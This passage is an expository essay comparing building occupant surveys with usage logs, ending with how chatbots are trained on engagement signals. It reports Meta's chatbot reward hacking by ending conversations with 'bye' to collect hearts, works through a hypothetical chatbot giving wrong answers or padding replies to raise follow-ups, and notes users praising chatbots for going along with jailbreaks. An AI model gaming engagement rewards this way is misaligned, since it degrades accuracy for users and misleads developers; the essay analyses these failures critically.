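That is plausible, and occupants' comments supported it. But two questionnaires can disagree without anyone exaggerating. Thermal comfort questionnaires usually ask how warm a person feels right now, while a post-occupancy questionnaire asks what the building is like in general. Someone who is comfortable on Tuesday afternoon can truthfully report that the office is usually too hot. Temperature readings can't show whether people are exaggerating either, because people who were promised air conditioning may mind a warm room more than people who never expected it. The study does show that an evaluator should not treat a low comfort score as a measurement of the indoor climate.

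Leaman and Bordass describe a milder version of the same problem, in which users may transfer their dissatisfaction to the lighting or noise when the temperature and ventilation are reasonably good. An owner who fixed the heating might then see the lighting score fall even though the lighting hadn't changed.

### The forgiveness index

Expectations can also push scores up. Leaman and Bordass use "forgiveness" for occupants' willingness to make allowances for a building, and they measure it with the forgiveness index. This is the score for overall comfort divided by the average of the scores for its components:

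Forgiveness index = overall comfort ÷ [(air in winter + air in summer + temperature in winter + temperature in summer + lighting + noise) / 6]

If the six components average 4.0 and overall comfort scores 4.24, the index is 1.06. An index above 1 means occupants rate overall comfort higher than the components on average. A much worse building, with components averaging 2.5 and overall comfort at 2.65, also has an index of 1.06, so the index does not measure how good a building is.

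Across 177 British buildings, the index averaged 1.09. It was lowest in air-conditioned buildings (1.05) and highest in naturally ventilated ones (1.15). Leaman and Bordass suggest that people make more allowances when they can see how a building is supposed to work, and an open window is easier to understand than a ventilation duct. Occupants' values may matter too. Deuble and de Dear's earlier study, *Green occupants for green buildings*, found that people with stronger environmental beliefs were more forgiving, particularly of buildings with green features such as natural ventilation through windows, but it did not establish which caused which.

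In interviews, occupants of the Brisbane office that Healey studied sounded frustrated, even though by this logic they should have been forgiving, because they worked in environmental management and the building was green. One said that the building's other qualities "mean nothing because we're never comfortable inside the building." Yet the BUS survey, which 22 of the 38 occupants returned, gave a forgiveness index of 1.06. That put the office in the 62nd percentile of the 50 Australian buildings that Healey used for comparison, though it would have been below the British average. All six components ranked below the 50th percentile, from noise at the 42nd down to lighting and summer air at the 26th.

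An index above 1 doesn't have to come from forgiveness. In Brisbane, overall comfort scored higher than every component except lighting, which could also happen if the occupants cared much more about lighting than about anything else. The interviews make this unlikely, since they were mostly about the air conditioning, but the index alone can't rule it out.

The numbering of the scale also affects the forgiveness index, because the index is a ratio. Bunn reports that a journal reviewer rejected the paper on the seven buildings partly because BUS scales run from 1 to 7 and not from −3 to +3. Subtracting 4 from each score converts one scale to the other and hardly matters for comparing averages. But components averaging 4.0 would average zero on the reviewer's scale, and calculating the index would mean dividing by zero.

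Healey learned more by comparing answers to the general and specific questions. In the BUS results, "OK" means a score did not differ significantly from those of the comparison buildings, and "poor" means it was significantly worse.

| Topic | General question | Specific questions with a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in winter | OK | Too cold, too variable |
| Temperature in summer | OK | Too variable |
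| Air in winter | OK | Too dry, too still |
| Light | OK | Too little natural light |
| Noise | OK | Too much from colleagues, too little from outside, very frequent interruptions |

Leaman and Bordass noticed the same tendency in Britain, where general questions produced more favorable ratings of green buildings than detailed ones did. Perhaps people make allowances when a question is general but not when it is about something specific, like drafts. An evaluator who had only the general questions would have found just one problem with the Brisbane building, the summer air, even though its occupants said they were never comfortable.

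### Who answers, and when

In Brisbane, 16 of the 38 occupants did not return the survey, so their views are unknown. According to Usable Buildings, 80% or more of occupants respond to paper questionnaires, but 50% or fewer respond to online versions, however well designed. People also take less care over typed comments.

Scores also depend on how much time respondents spend in the building. Usable Buildings reports that part-time staff give higher scores, and that people generally claim to like a building more if they are seldom there. *Productivity in Buildings* notes that people who come in once or twice a week usually respond more positively than those who come in all five days. An employer who let staff work from home for half the week could therefore raise the office's score without changing anything in it. Usable Buildings prefers to report such scores without adjusting them statistically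 for differences in who responded.

The time of year also complicates the scores. The BUS survey asks about summer and winter at the same time, so respondents have to answer at least one of them from memory. Healey's respondents filled it in during May, after a summer of breakdowns and before the worst of the winter.

One remedy is to survey occupants repeatedly. Dávalos Quevedo, Luna Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-occupancy evaluation*, tried both a one-time survey and repeated ratings on one floor of an office in Dortmund, Germany, before a renovation. In March 2023, they emailed 60 employees a questionnaire that took about 15 minutes and was open for one day, and 56 completed it. In June, they put QR codes on every desk and at every office entrance. For three weeks, anyone could scan a code and rate the room as often as they liked.

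The QR codes brought in 168 responses, about 11 per working day. Participation peaked at the start, with around 35 responses, and then generally declined. Mondays accounted for 35% of the responses and Fridays for 7%. The single offices produced little or no feedback, probably because anyone could have worked out who sent it. The café, which everyone could use, was one of the two places with the most feedback. It also had the lowest scores for privacy and storage, which matter little in a room meant for chance meetings.

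Satisfaction was low overall under both methods, and lowest in open-plan areas. But on a five-point scale, the score for the office's color scheme fell from 3.0 in March to below 2.0 in June, and the score for its materials fell from above 3.0 to 2.0. The rating of the thermal environment also fell, but that may have been due to summer. The color scheme presumably did not change, so its lower score more likely came from the method or from who chose to answer. The researchers could not link answers to individuals, so one dissatisfied employee could have submitted many of the 168 responses.

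The single questionnaire better captured what the whole staff thought, while the QR code responses could show which room was bothering people and on which day. These responses are closer to momentary ratings and share their usual weakness, since people give them only when they feel like it.

### A fan with and without control

People who feel in control of their office climate tend to be more satisfied with it. Hellwig and colleagues cite a naturally ventilated building where, in summer, people who felt highly in control were comfortable at a temperature 1.5°C higher than people who felt little control. A survey can't show whether the feeling made the heat easier to bear, or whether people felt in control because their windows actually cooled them. Two laboratory experiments tried to separate the feeling of control from its physical effect.

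For *Comfort and performance impact of personal control over thermal environment in summer* (2015), Boerstra, te Kulve and colleagues put 23 people in a room at 28°C for two sessions of about two and a half hours each. Each person had a desk fan. In the first session, participants adjusted it as they liked, and the researchers recorded the air speeds. In the second, the researchers ran the fans from the next room and reproduced each person's pattern of air speeds. They also hid the control knob, according to an earlier report, *Effect of personal control over thermal environment*. Participants therefore had the same breeze in both sessions but controlled it only in the first.

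As expected, participants felt more in control in the first session, but they were no more comfortable, and symptoms like those associated with "sick" buildings were no milder. They performed better in the second session, both by their own assessment and on tests. Still, about two-thirds said they preferred to have control.

The result for performance is the weakest. The researchers could replay the air speeds only after recording them, so the session with control always came first, and participants may have done better in the second session because they had already practiced the tests. The result for comfort is more convincing, but it doesn't show that an office could take away people's fans. The researchers' fan repeated what each person had already chosen, while an automatic system in a real office would have to guess what each person wanted.

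The ceiling-fan experiment that Hellwig and colleagues describe varied the breeze instead, and participants rated a weak control no better than none. *Study confirms effect of ceiling fans* (Landgraf, 2014) reports that 21 people spent one day under each condition in a test office in Karlsruhe, while the room warmed from one degree below the calculated comfort temperature to three degrees above it. "There clearly is no placebo effect," said Marcel Schweiker, who directed the construction of the test office. The conference paper, *Presenting LOBSTER, an innovative climate chamber*, found only minor differences in performance, which is another reason to give little weight to the performance result from the desk fans.

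Together, the experiments suggest that over a few hours, comfort depends on the breeze and not on who controls it. They can't show what happens over years in the same office, where people may value being able to cope with next week's heat for its own sake. Whether control seems to matter also depends on the question asked, because it made no difference to how comfortable people said they were but did affect which session they said they preferred. Both answers are stated satisfaction, and there is no reason to think that either was insincere.

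### Checking scores against other evidence

Few of these critics want to abandon surveys. Deuble and de Dear object that post-occupancy evaluations have typically lacked physical measurements and information about context, and they recommend a more holistic approach. Healey concludes that interviews should accompany surveys. Bunn compared changes in scores with occupants' written comments and with detailed records of how each building had changed. If satisfaction with noise falls after a company fits more desks onto a floor, and the comments are about noise, the score is much harder to dismiss as general grumbling.

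The Berkeley survey is likely to change. Buildings & Cities' *What Have We Learnt from 20 Years of Occupant Surveys?* summarizes the recommendations of Graham and colleagues, who note that the survey focuses on problems and suggest asking what works well too. They also recommend asking what people had expected of the space, which would help show whether a high score reflects a good office or low expectations. They propose shorter surveys on phones or wearable devices, paired with sensors that record when people are there.

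Keeping a survey short limits how many specific features it can ask about. Leaman recommends no more than two pages, no leading questions, and room for only one sentence of comment, "otherwise you will get a thesis." Anything more detailed belongs in an interview. *Closing the Loop* reports that BUS has cut its standard survey to 20 questions about the respondent's background and 45 about the building. In Dortmund, however, the researchers learned that people mainly disliked their desks, not their chairs, only after splitting one question into two.

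Graham and colleagues found that the Berkeley survey's 16 satisfaction questions fall into seven groups, with answers in each group tending to rise and fall together, and they suggest that the survey could use fewer questions. A shorter survey is reasonable for describing 900 buildings but riskier for diagnosing one, because two questions that usually get the same answer are most useful in the building where the answers differ. The Brisbane office scored "OK" for its winter temperature, and a shorter survey might not have included a question about whether people were cold.

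## Why use and judgment come apart

In the buildings described so far, people's actions and statements disagreed for different reasons. The Brisbane staff opened windows because the air conditioning had failed, and families in San Diego stayed out of a garden they had never heard of. Their choices were constrained or uninformed, so their behavior was a poor guide to what they would have liked. In other cases the statement is misleading, either because it is inaccurate or because it describes what a person would like to want. The second reason could explain why people told Whyte's group they wanted an "oasis" when the crowds were on the steps. Sometimes a free and well-informed person chooses against their own considered values, like someone who means to watch one video before bed and ends up watching twelve.

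Feeds and chatbots can tempt people to act against their own values, which makes their usage logs harder to interpret than records of how people use a building. Hardly anyone opens a window on impulse and regrets it an hour later. An analyst who learns that the air conditioning was broken can make sense of the window log. But when people act against their own values, the log can still be misleading even if it is complete and accurate and they were free to leave at any time.

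### When impulse prolongs a session

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips and a host who wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take them away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have refilled it without worrying.

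In the model behind the example, each user has two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. "System 2" looks ahead and judges whether the time is well spent. System 1 is faster, so if an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item automatically. System 2 can end the session only when System 1 has lost interest.

In a simplified version, impulse alone decides how long a session lasts, and continues it with probability p after each item. The user sees the first item for certain, the second with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on. The mean number of items is therefore

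1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p)

Suppose a company is choosing between two feeds. An item's value is how much the user, on reflection, thinks it was worth compared with what else they could have been doing.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that impulse continues the session (p) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Mean number of items | 10 | 2 |
| Value of each item to the user | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Mean value of a session | −1 | +1 |

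The user spends five times as long on feed A but values feed B more. A company that tests both and keeps the one people use longer will choose the feed that leaves them worse off. This can happen even if the company only wants to make its users happy, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume, because it mistakes time spent for a measure of happiness.

In the full model, system 2 also wants something from the session. Each item is worth v to it on average, and W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. The session then consists of a part the user wants, followed by an overrun in which impulse keeps the user there for no benefit:

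Mean length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Mean net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | p | Mean length | Mean net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 items | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 items | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 items | 1 |
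| More moreish still | 0.5 | 2/3 | 4 items | 0 |

A four-item session is worth 4 to a user whose interest lasts and nothing to a user who can't stop, and the company can't tell these users apart by session length. If p rises above 2/3, the value becomes negative and the user stops visiting. The company would see use climb steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users who announce they are deleting their accounts.

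More tempting content may also be more enjoyable on reflection, so it is not always worse. If v rises from 2 to 2 + 2p in this example, the net value of a session increases at first and peaks at 3, when sessions average three items. Session length keeps growing to about 7.4 items, by which point the net value has fallen to zero. A company that increased engagement would help its users at first, but it could not tell from session lengths when to stop.

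The full model assumes that users can foresee how a visit will turn out on average, so they would never open feed A. In this model, whether people come at all is therefore better evidence than how long they stay, although in real life people also open apps out of habit. The model also treats system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, which is a decision about whose judgment has authority that the mathematics cannot settle. Finally, it assumes that tastes are fixed, so using a feed today does not change how much a person wants it tomorrow.

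### Decision utility and experienced utility

In the model, the user has a correct valuation even if impulse overrides it. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, give reasons to doubt this. They distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from experienced utility, how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through. Economists infer decision utility from what people choose, while researchers can measure experienced utility by asking people how they feel from moment to moment.

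Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Every morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is equally willing to use either toaster. The two have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility. This difference arises because he lacks information, not because an impulse overpowers him.

People with normal memories make similar mistakes. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, participants held one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When the researchers asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% of the 32 participants chose the longer one. Among the 21 whose pain had clearly declined during the extra 30 seconds, 17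 chose it.

Kahneman and colleagues explain this by how people remember an episode. People later judge it by the average of its worst moment and its last moments, and its duration hardly matters. Patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Their later ratings of the procedure correlated at 0.67 with this average and at only 0.03 with its length. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before, and the half who had it remembered the whole procedure as less bad.

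In the cold-water experiment, people's choices matched their memories but not the pain they had reported at the time. So a later judgment is not necessarily more accurate than an immediate one. However, when people compared descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side, they almost always chose the one with less pain. People seem to need the relevant facts in front of them to judge well on reflection, and time alone does not provide those facts.

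These were short, unpleasant episodes that people could only endure, so the same rule may not hold for a month of using an app. Kahneman and colleagues also say that experienced utility is the right standard only where a separate value judgment makes it so, and they do not claim that pleasure is all that matters. A student, for example, may find an evening of algebra unpleasant and still be right to call it time well spent.

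### Wanting and liking

Neuroscience offers one explanation of how people can keep choosing something they do not enjoy. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) distinguish liking, the pleasure of receiving a reward, from "wanting," a pull toward the reward, often triggered by a cue. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because, unlike an ordinary desire, it can be unconscious.

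In the earliest experiments, researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the regions of rats' brains that drive the pursuit of rewards. The rats never ate on their own, but when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, they still made the facial movements that rats make when they like a taste. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food more but showed no more pleasure in it. People with Parkinson's disease, who also lack dopamine, gave normal ratings to milkshakes even when they were apathetic about rewards.

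Robinson and Berridge theorize that repeated drug use makes the "wanting" system more reactive in vulnerable people, so they want the drug more but enjoy it the same amount or less. This would be one way for p to rise over time in Kleinberg's model. But not every long session is a small addiction. Robinson and Berridge estimate that even among people who try heroin, 25% to 40% become addicted. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out a rival theory, by Rolls, that doesn't separate wanting from pleasure in this way. In his theory, a single specification of what counts as a reward produces both the effort to get it and the feeling on receiving it.

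Robinson and Berridge also describe a case in which a behavioral trace was more accurate than what people said. Cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They reported that both buttons delivered only salt water, and often insisted that they had sampled the two equally, but the record showed that they had pressed the cocaine button more. The record was accurate about what they did, but it does not show that the cocaine was good for them.

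This makes "wanting" awkward to measure. *Issues in Measuring and Interpreting Human Appetite* notes that people are good at reporting how much they like a food but find it harder to judge their implicit wanting for it. Researchers can instead measure how hard someone will work for a reward, but *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* points out that this confuses the motive with the behavior the motive is supposed to explain. For example, an analyst who infers wanting from a return visit cannot then use that wanting to explain the visit.

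### Twitter's ranking and its users' preferences

If these accounts are right, a system that selects content for engagement should sometimes select things its users say they don't want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Twitter, now X. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would take actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes.

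In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed for comparison, since a timeline may contain angry tweets simply because its owner follows angry people. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

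The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers varied. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of about 0.2 SD small and one of 0.8 SD large.

| Measure | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Users wanted to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Users wanted to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |
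| Anger expressed, all topics | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political only | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |

Across all topics, people slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm chose. The gap between use and judgment appeared in politics, where the algorithm selected much angrier tweets and users valued its selection less. Twitter's own experiments had already shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. However, the audit compared people's answers with the algorithm's predictions of what users would engage with, not with what these 806 people actually clicked on.

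A second analysis by Milli and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that participants were only saying what sounded respectable. They re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, though people trying to look good would presumably have rejected those too.

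So the answers seem fairly sincere, but a timeline built from them could show people even less of what their opponents think. The 20 tweets may exaggerate this problem, because the algorithm had picked about half of them and few may have been civil tweets from the other side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the audit captured each timeline at a single moment.

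### Liking and wanting over a month

The trial by Kirk and colleagues measured change over time, which both the audit and Kleinberg's model leave out. They randomly assigned people to one of five versions of a chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm. People found the warm versions more engaging, but this lead shrank over four weeks. The researchers also asked participants every week how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, and used the answers as a measure of wanting.

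Sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week on a 100-point scale, and faster with warmer versions of the chatbot. By the end, people who had talked to a warm version scored about 6 points higher on how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future than people who had talked to a cold one. Yet they did not find the warm versions more helpful, and their emotional and social health was no better. People in every group felt less understood by the chatbot over time, and this decline was faster with the warmer versions. The moderately warm version had the strongest effects on both liking and attachment, while the warmest put some people off.

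Kirk and colleagues also tracked each person's liking and wanting separately. Both increased for 45.2% of participants and declined for 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency.

That last figure is less alarming than it sounds, because random drift in ratings alone could put about a quarter of people in each group. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is better evidence, since random drift should affect all versions alike. For every 23 people assigned to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern of wanting more and liking less. When the conversations were also about emotional topics instead of government policy, the increase was one in every 11 people.

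Even so, this is mostly a gap between two kinds of stated satisfaction. Participants reported their sadness at the end of the week, whereas Robinson and Berridge describe an unconscious pull. Much of the increase also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot. Attendance could not serve as a behavioral measure because the researchers paid participants.

The trial also included one behavioral test. At the end of the study, participants could choose to spend some extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The 44% who did so had reported much more sadness than the others, with an average of 65.6 against 35.9, so their behavior matched their reports. But on average, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm versions than to cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version, and some of them may just have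 been polite. The trial therefore gives good evidence that reported liking and reported attachment can diverge, but much weaker evidence that behavior follows attachment.

### What Character.AI users say they use it for

People's accounts of how they use a chatbot can also differ from their chat records. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Only 11.8% said companionship was their main use, but 51.0% described their relationship with the chatbots in words such as "friend" or "partner." Of the 237 people who donated their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that an AI model classified as companionship.

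Most of the gap between the three figures may exist because they measure different things, which is a simpler explanation than people hiding their loneliness from the researchers or from themselves. One question asked for a single main use, and a person can mainly want entertainment and sometimes want company. The question about relationships asked for a few keywords and gave "friend" and "partner" among its examples, so some people probably used those words who would not have thought of them otherwise. A romantic conversation on Character.AI may be part of a story that the user is writing.

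Zhang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, while those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if their use was intensive. Among those who donated chats, the link between intensity and higher well-being disappeared. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) implies causation. But the data come from a single survey, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot.

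This study's "intensity" scale combined behavior with attitudes. It asked how many minutes a day people had chatted in the past week, whether they were proud of using chatbots, and whether they would be sorry to lose them. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, reports a test of whether behavioral and attitudinal intensity were distinct. A statistical model that separated them fitted the answers slightly better, but the two correlated at 0.88, and the researchers kept a single scale.

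Both halves of the scale are answers to the same questionnaire, and people who feel attached to a chatbot may also remember using it more, so a correlation that high doesn't establish that use and attachment rarely diverge. To find out whether they do, the researchers would have had to compare the attitudes with minutes from Character.AI's usage log.

### When a costly choice is better evidence than an answer

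Many economists would say that all these questionnaires measure the wrong thing. Kahneman and colleagues summarize the standard argument, which they reject: nobody can observe another person's pleasure, and nobody needs to, because a rational person who wants pleasure will choose whatever brings the most of it. A related, more practical argument is that stating a preference commits a person to nothing. Anyone can tick a box in favor of serious journalism, but someone who pays for a subscription probably means it.

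The practical argument is partly right. Choices that require a sacrifice are more sincere, because people seldom give up money or time to impress a researcher. But a sincere choice can still be a mistake. The people who chose the longer cold-water trial accepted 30 extra seconds of pain, and people with addictions may give up far more. In both cases, the sacrifice shows how strongly the option attracted them, not that it was good for them.

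Like any revealed preference, a choice that requires people to give something up is good evidence only if they are informed and free to choose otherwise. They must also face everything they would be giving up when they decide, and it helps if they have tried the options before. WeWork's bookings came fairly close to this, since members reserved rooms in advance and could often have chosen another. A feed is almost the opposite, because the next video takes a few seconds and the user never has to decide whether to spend the whole evening watching.

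In Kleinberg's model, if impulse plays no role (p is zero), users leave when they have had enough. Content that holds their interest for longer then produces both longer sessions and more value, so a company that maximizes time spent is doing what its users want.

But this works only if each item stays as valuable as before. In the earlier example, sessions with the original content had two items and a net value of 2. If q rises to 0.75 while v falls from 2 to 1.25, sessions double to four items and their net value falls to 1. A chatbot could produce this pattern by spreading the help it used to give in two replies over four, even if its users had no trouble stopping.

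## Training AI on usage logs

A company that trains a chatbot on conversation length may reward it for stretching its help over more replies.

Developers still have good reasons to train on logs. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, handles over 400 million autocomplete requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain). It gets this data almost for free but would have to pay raters. Logs also come from people with real tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes work at Meta, argues that paid raters, who follow guidelines written by researchers, may not share the priorities of everyday users.

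### From a log to a trained model

An early example of training AI on usage logs comes from Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), the company's researchers say openly that they want users to stay longer and come back more often.

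The first step was to choose an event in the log. The simplest was the user sending another message. Another was the user pressing a button to get a different reply.

The simplest rule for labeling replies counted a reply as engaging (1) if the user wrote anything afterward, and as not engaging (0) if it was the last reply in the conversation. This rule requires no human raters, but it assumes that users leave because of the last reply rather than for unrelated reasons, such as having to catch a bus.

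Most people leave no feedback even on replies they like. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a copied reply as one that the user both liked and acted on. Suppose 80% of users like a joke and 5% of those copy it, while 50% like a piece of code and 60% of those copy it. Then 4% of users copy the joke and 30% copy the code, although more people liked the joke. A developer who labels every uncopied reply a failure will underrate jokes.

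The Chai researchers then trained a reward model to predict these labels. Training it on ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the improvement in conversation length, while making the model ten times larger added about 5. The gain from more data is one reason companies with large logs want to use them.

Chai's researchers used best-of-N, which is quicker than changing the chatbot itself through reinforcement learning. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one.

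Finally, they ran a live A/B test, randomly assigning new users to a chatbot with or without a reward model. Each group had at least 10,000 people and was followed for 30 days. Retention is the share of users still using the app on a given day. The table shows how three reward models changed the results compared with using none.

| Event the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
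|---|---|---|
| The user sends another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the gap between 12% and 25% is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The result fits the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which whether people come back is better evidence than how long they stay. But retention still measures use, and the experiment did not test whether coming back made anyone better off.

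*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) studied Zo, a chatbot that Microsoft ran before the current generation of AI. The 10% of users with the longest sessions tended to have fewer sessions. This is only a correlation, and some of those users may have stopped because one long session satisfied their curiosity.

Session length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. When Irvine and colleagues delayed the chatbot's replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

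### An ambiguous trace becomes a target

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula and gets one that adds up the wrong column. The user complains, gets another faulty formula, complains again, gets a correct one, and leaves. Under Chai's simplest rule, both faulty formulas get the label 1 and the correct one gets 0. If a second user gets the correct formula immediately and leaves, that formula also gets 0. The first conversation was longer because the chatbot's first two answers were wrong.

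Chai designed its rule for entertainment, where it makes more sense because a user who leaves may well be bored. A general assistant's logs often include both users who want a formula and users who want company.

Training an AI on a misread trace changes the behavior that produced the trace, whereas a building evaluator who wrongly concludes from an open window that occupants love fresh air does not make anyone open more windows.

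A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a chatbot answers correctly 80% of the time. Of the users who get a correct answer, 30% write again, and of those who get a wrong one, 80% do. Overall, 40% of replies get a follow-up:

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40

An analyst who takes follow-ups as a sign of interest will think too well of the wrong answers, but the chatbot will still be right 80% of the time. Now suppose the company trains a reward model to predict follow-ups and uses it to pick the best of four replies. Wrong answers score higher, so the user sees a correct answer only if all four replies are correct:

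0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80% | 41% |
| Replies that get a follow-up | 40% | 60% |

The company would see follow-ups rise by half and might release the new version. The example assumes that the reward model always distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and that the four replies are independent. A real reward model would be less reliable and would probably reduce accuracy less. It might instead favor other features that bring users back, such as a vague ending.

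Recommendation systems have the same problem to a lesser degree. Twitter's algorithm could only choose among tweets that people had written, whereas a chatbot can write whatever scores well.

### Love reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues at Meta looked for a signal that was harder to misread than a long conversation. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. Like a thumbs-up, this is both an act and a statement. The researchers chose it because there were enough hearts to train on, their meaning was clearly positive, and people who gave them were more likely to come back.

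After adjusting for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, the researchers found that love reactions had the strongest positive correlation with still being active 8 to 14 days later. Thumbs-ups had a weaker positive correlation, and thumbs-downs had a negative one. But people who already like a product may both give love reactions and come back, so persuading a user to give one would not necessarily bring that user back.

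Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers therefore built a set of a million examples, 10% of which had hearts, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one. When they tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts. A company could therefore also use the reward model outside training, to predict how users will react to a new version before releasing it.

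They then trained the chatbot with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight for hearts varied. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
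| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increases are smaller than they may sound. At a starting rate of 0.1%, an increase of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The 9.7% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one person may have written many of them.

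People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. With the highest weight on hearts, the chatbot sometimes ended conversations for no reason. In one case, it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns behavior that raises its score without providing what the score was supposed to measure.

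Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on conversation length might well have had the opposite effect, since a question prompts another message. So two companies that want satisfied users could train their chatbots to behave in opposite ways, depending on which signal they use.

The reward model for hearts had other weaknesses. It sometimes penalized the chatbot for rightly refusing a request, and it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Users can hardly reward accuracy when they don't know whether an answer is accurate. Meta's researchers concluded that the reward model was mainly useful for improving tone. They preferred the chatbot version with the smaller weight, which received some of the extra hearts and showed no obvious reward hacking.

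### Follow-up messages

A user's next message often has more information than a heart reaction, because it may explain what was wrong. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such messages in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their conversations. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots, so it contains more tests and odd requests.

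The researchers manually checked every user message after the first in 109 conversations for implicit feedback. They counted praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for missing information. More than half of the later messages contained feedback, and most of it was negative.

Finding this feedback automatically is harder. When the researchers had the AI model GPT-4o-mini look for it in whole conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of all the messages that did. A developer who trains on the flagged messages will therefore include many that contain no feedback and miss most of the real feedback.

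Praise was an unreliable training signal in LMSYS. The requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and many were "jailbreaks," or attempts to get a chatbot to break its rules. Users praised the chatbot for going along with them. Training a chatbot to write more replies like the ones that received praise could make it easier to misuse.

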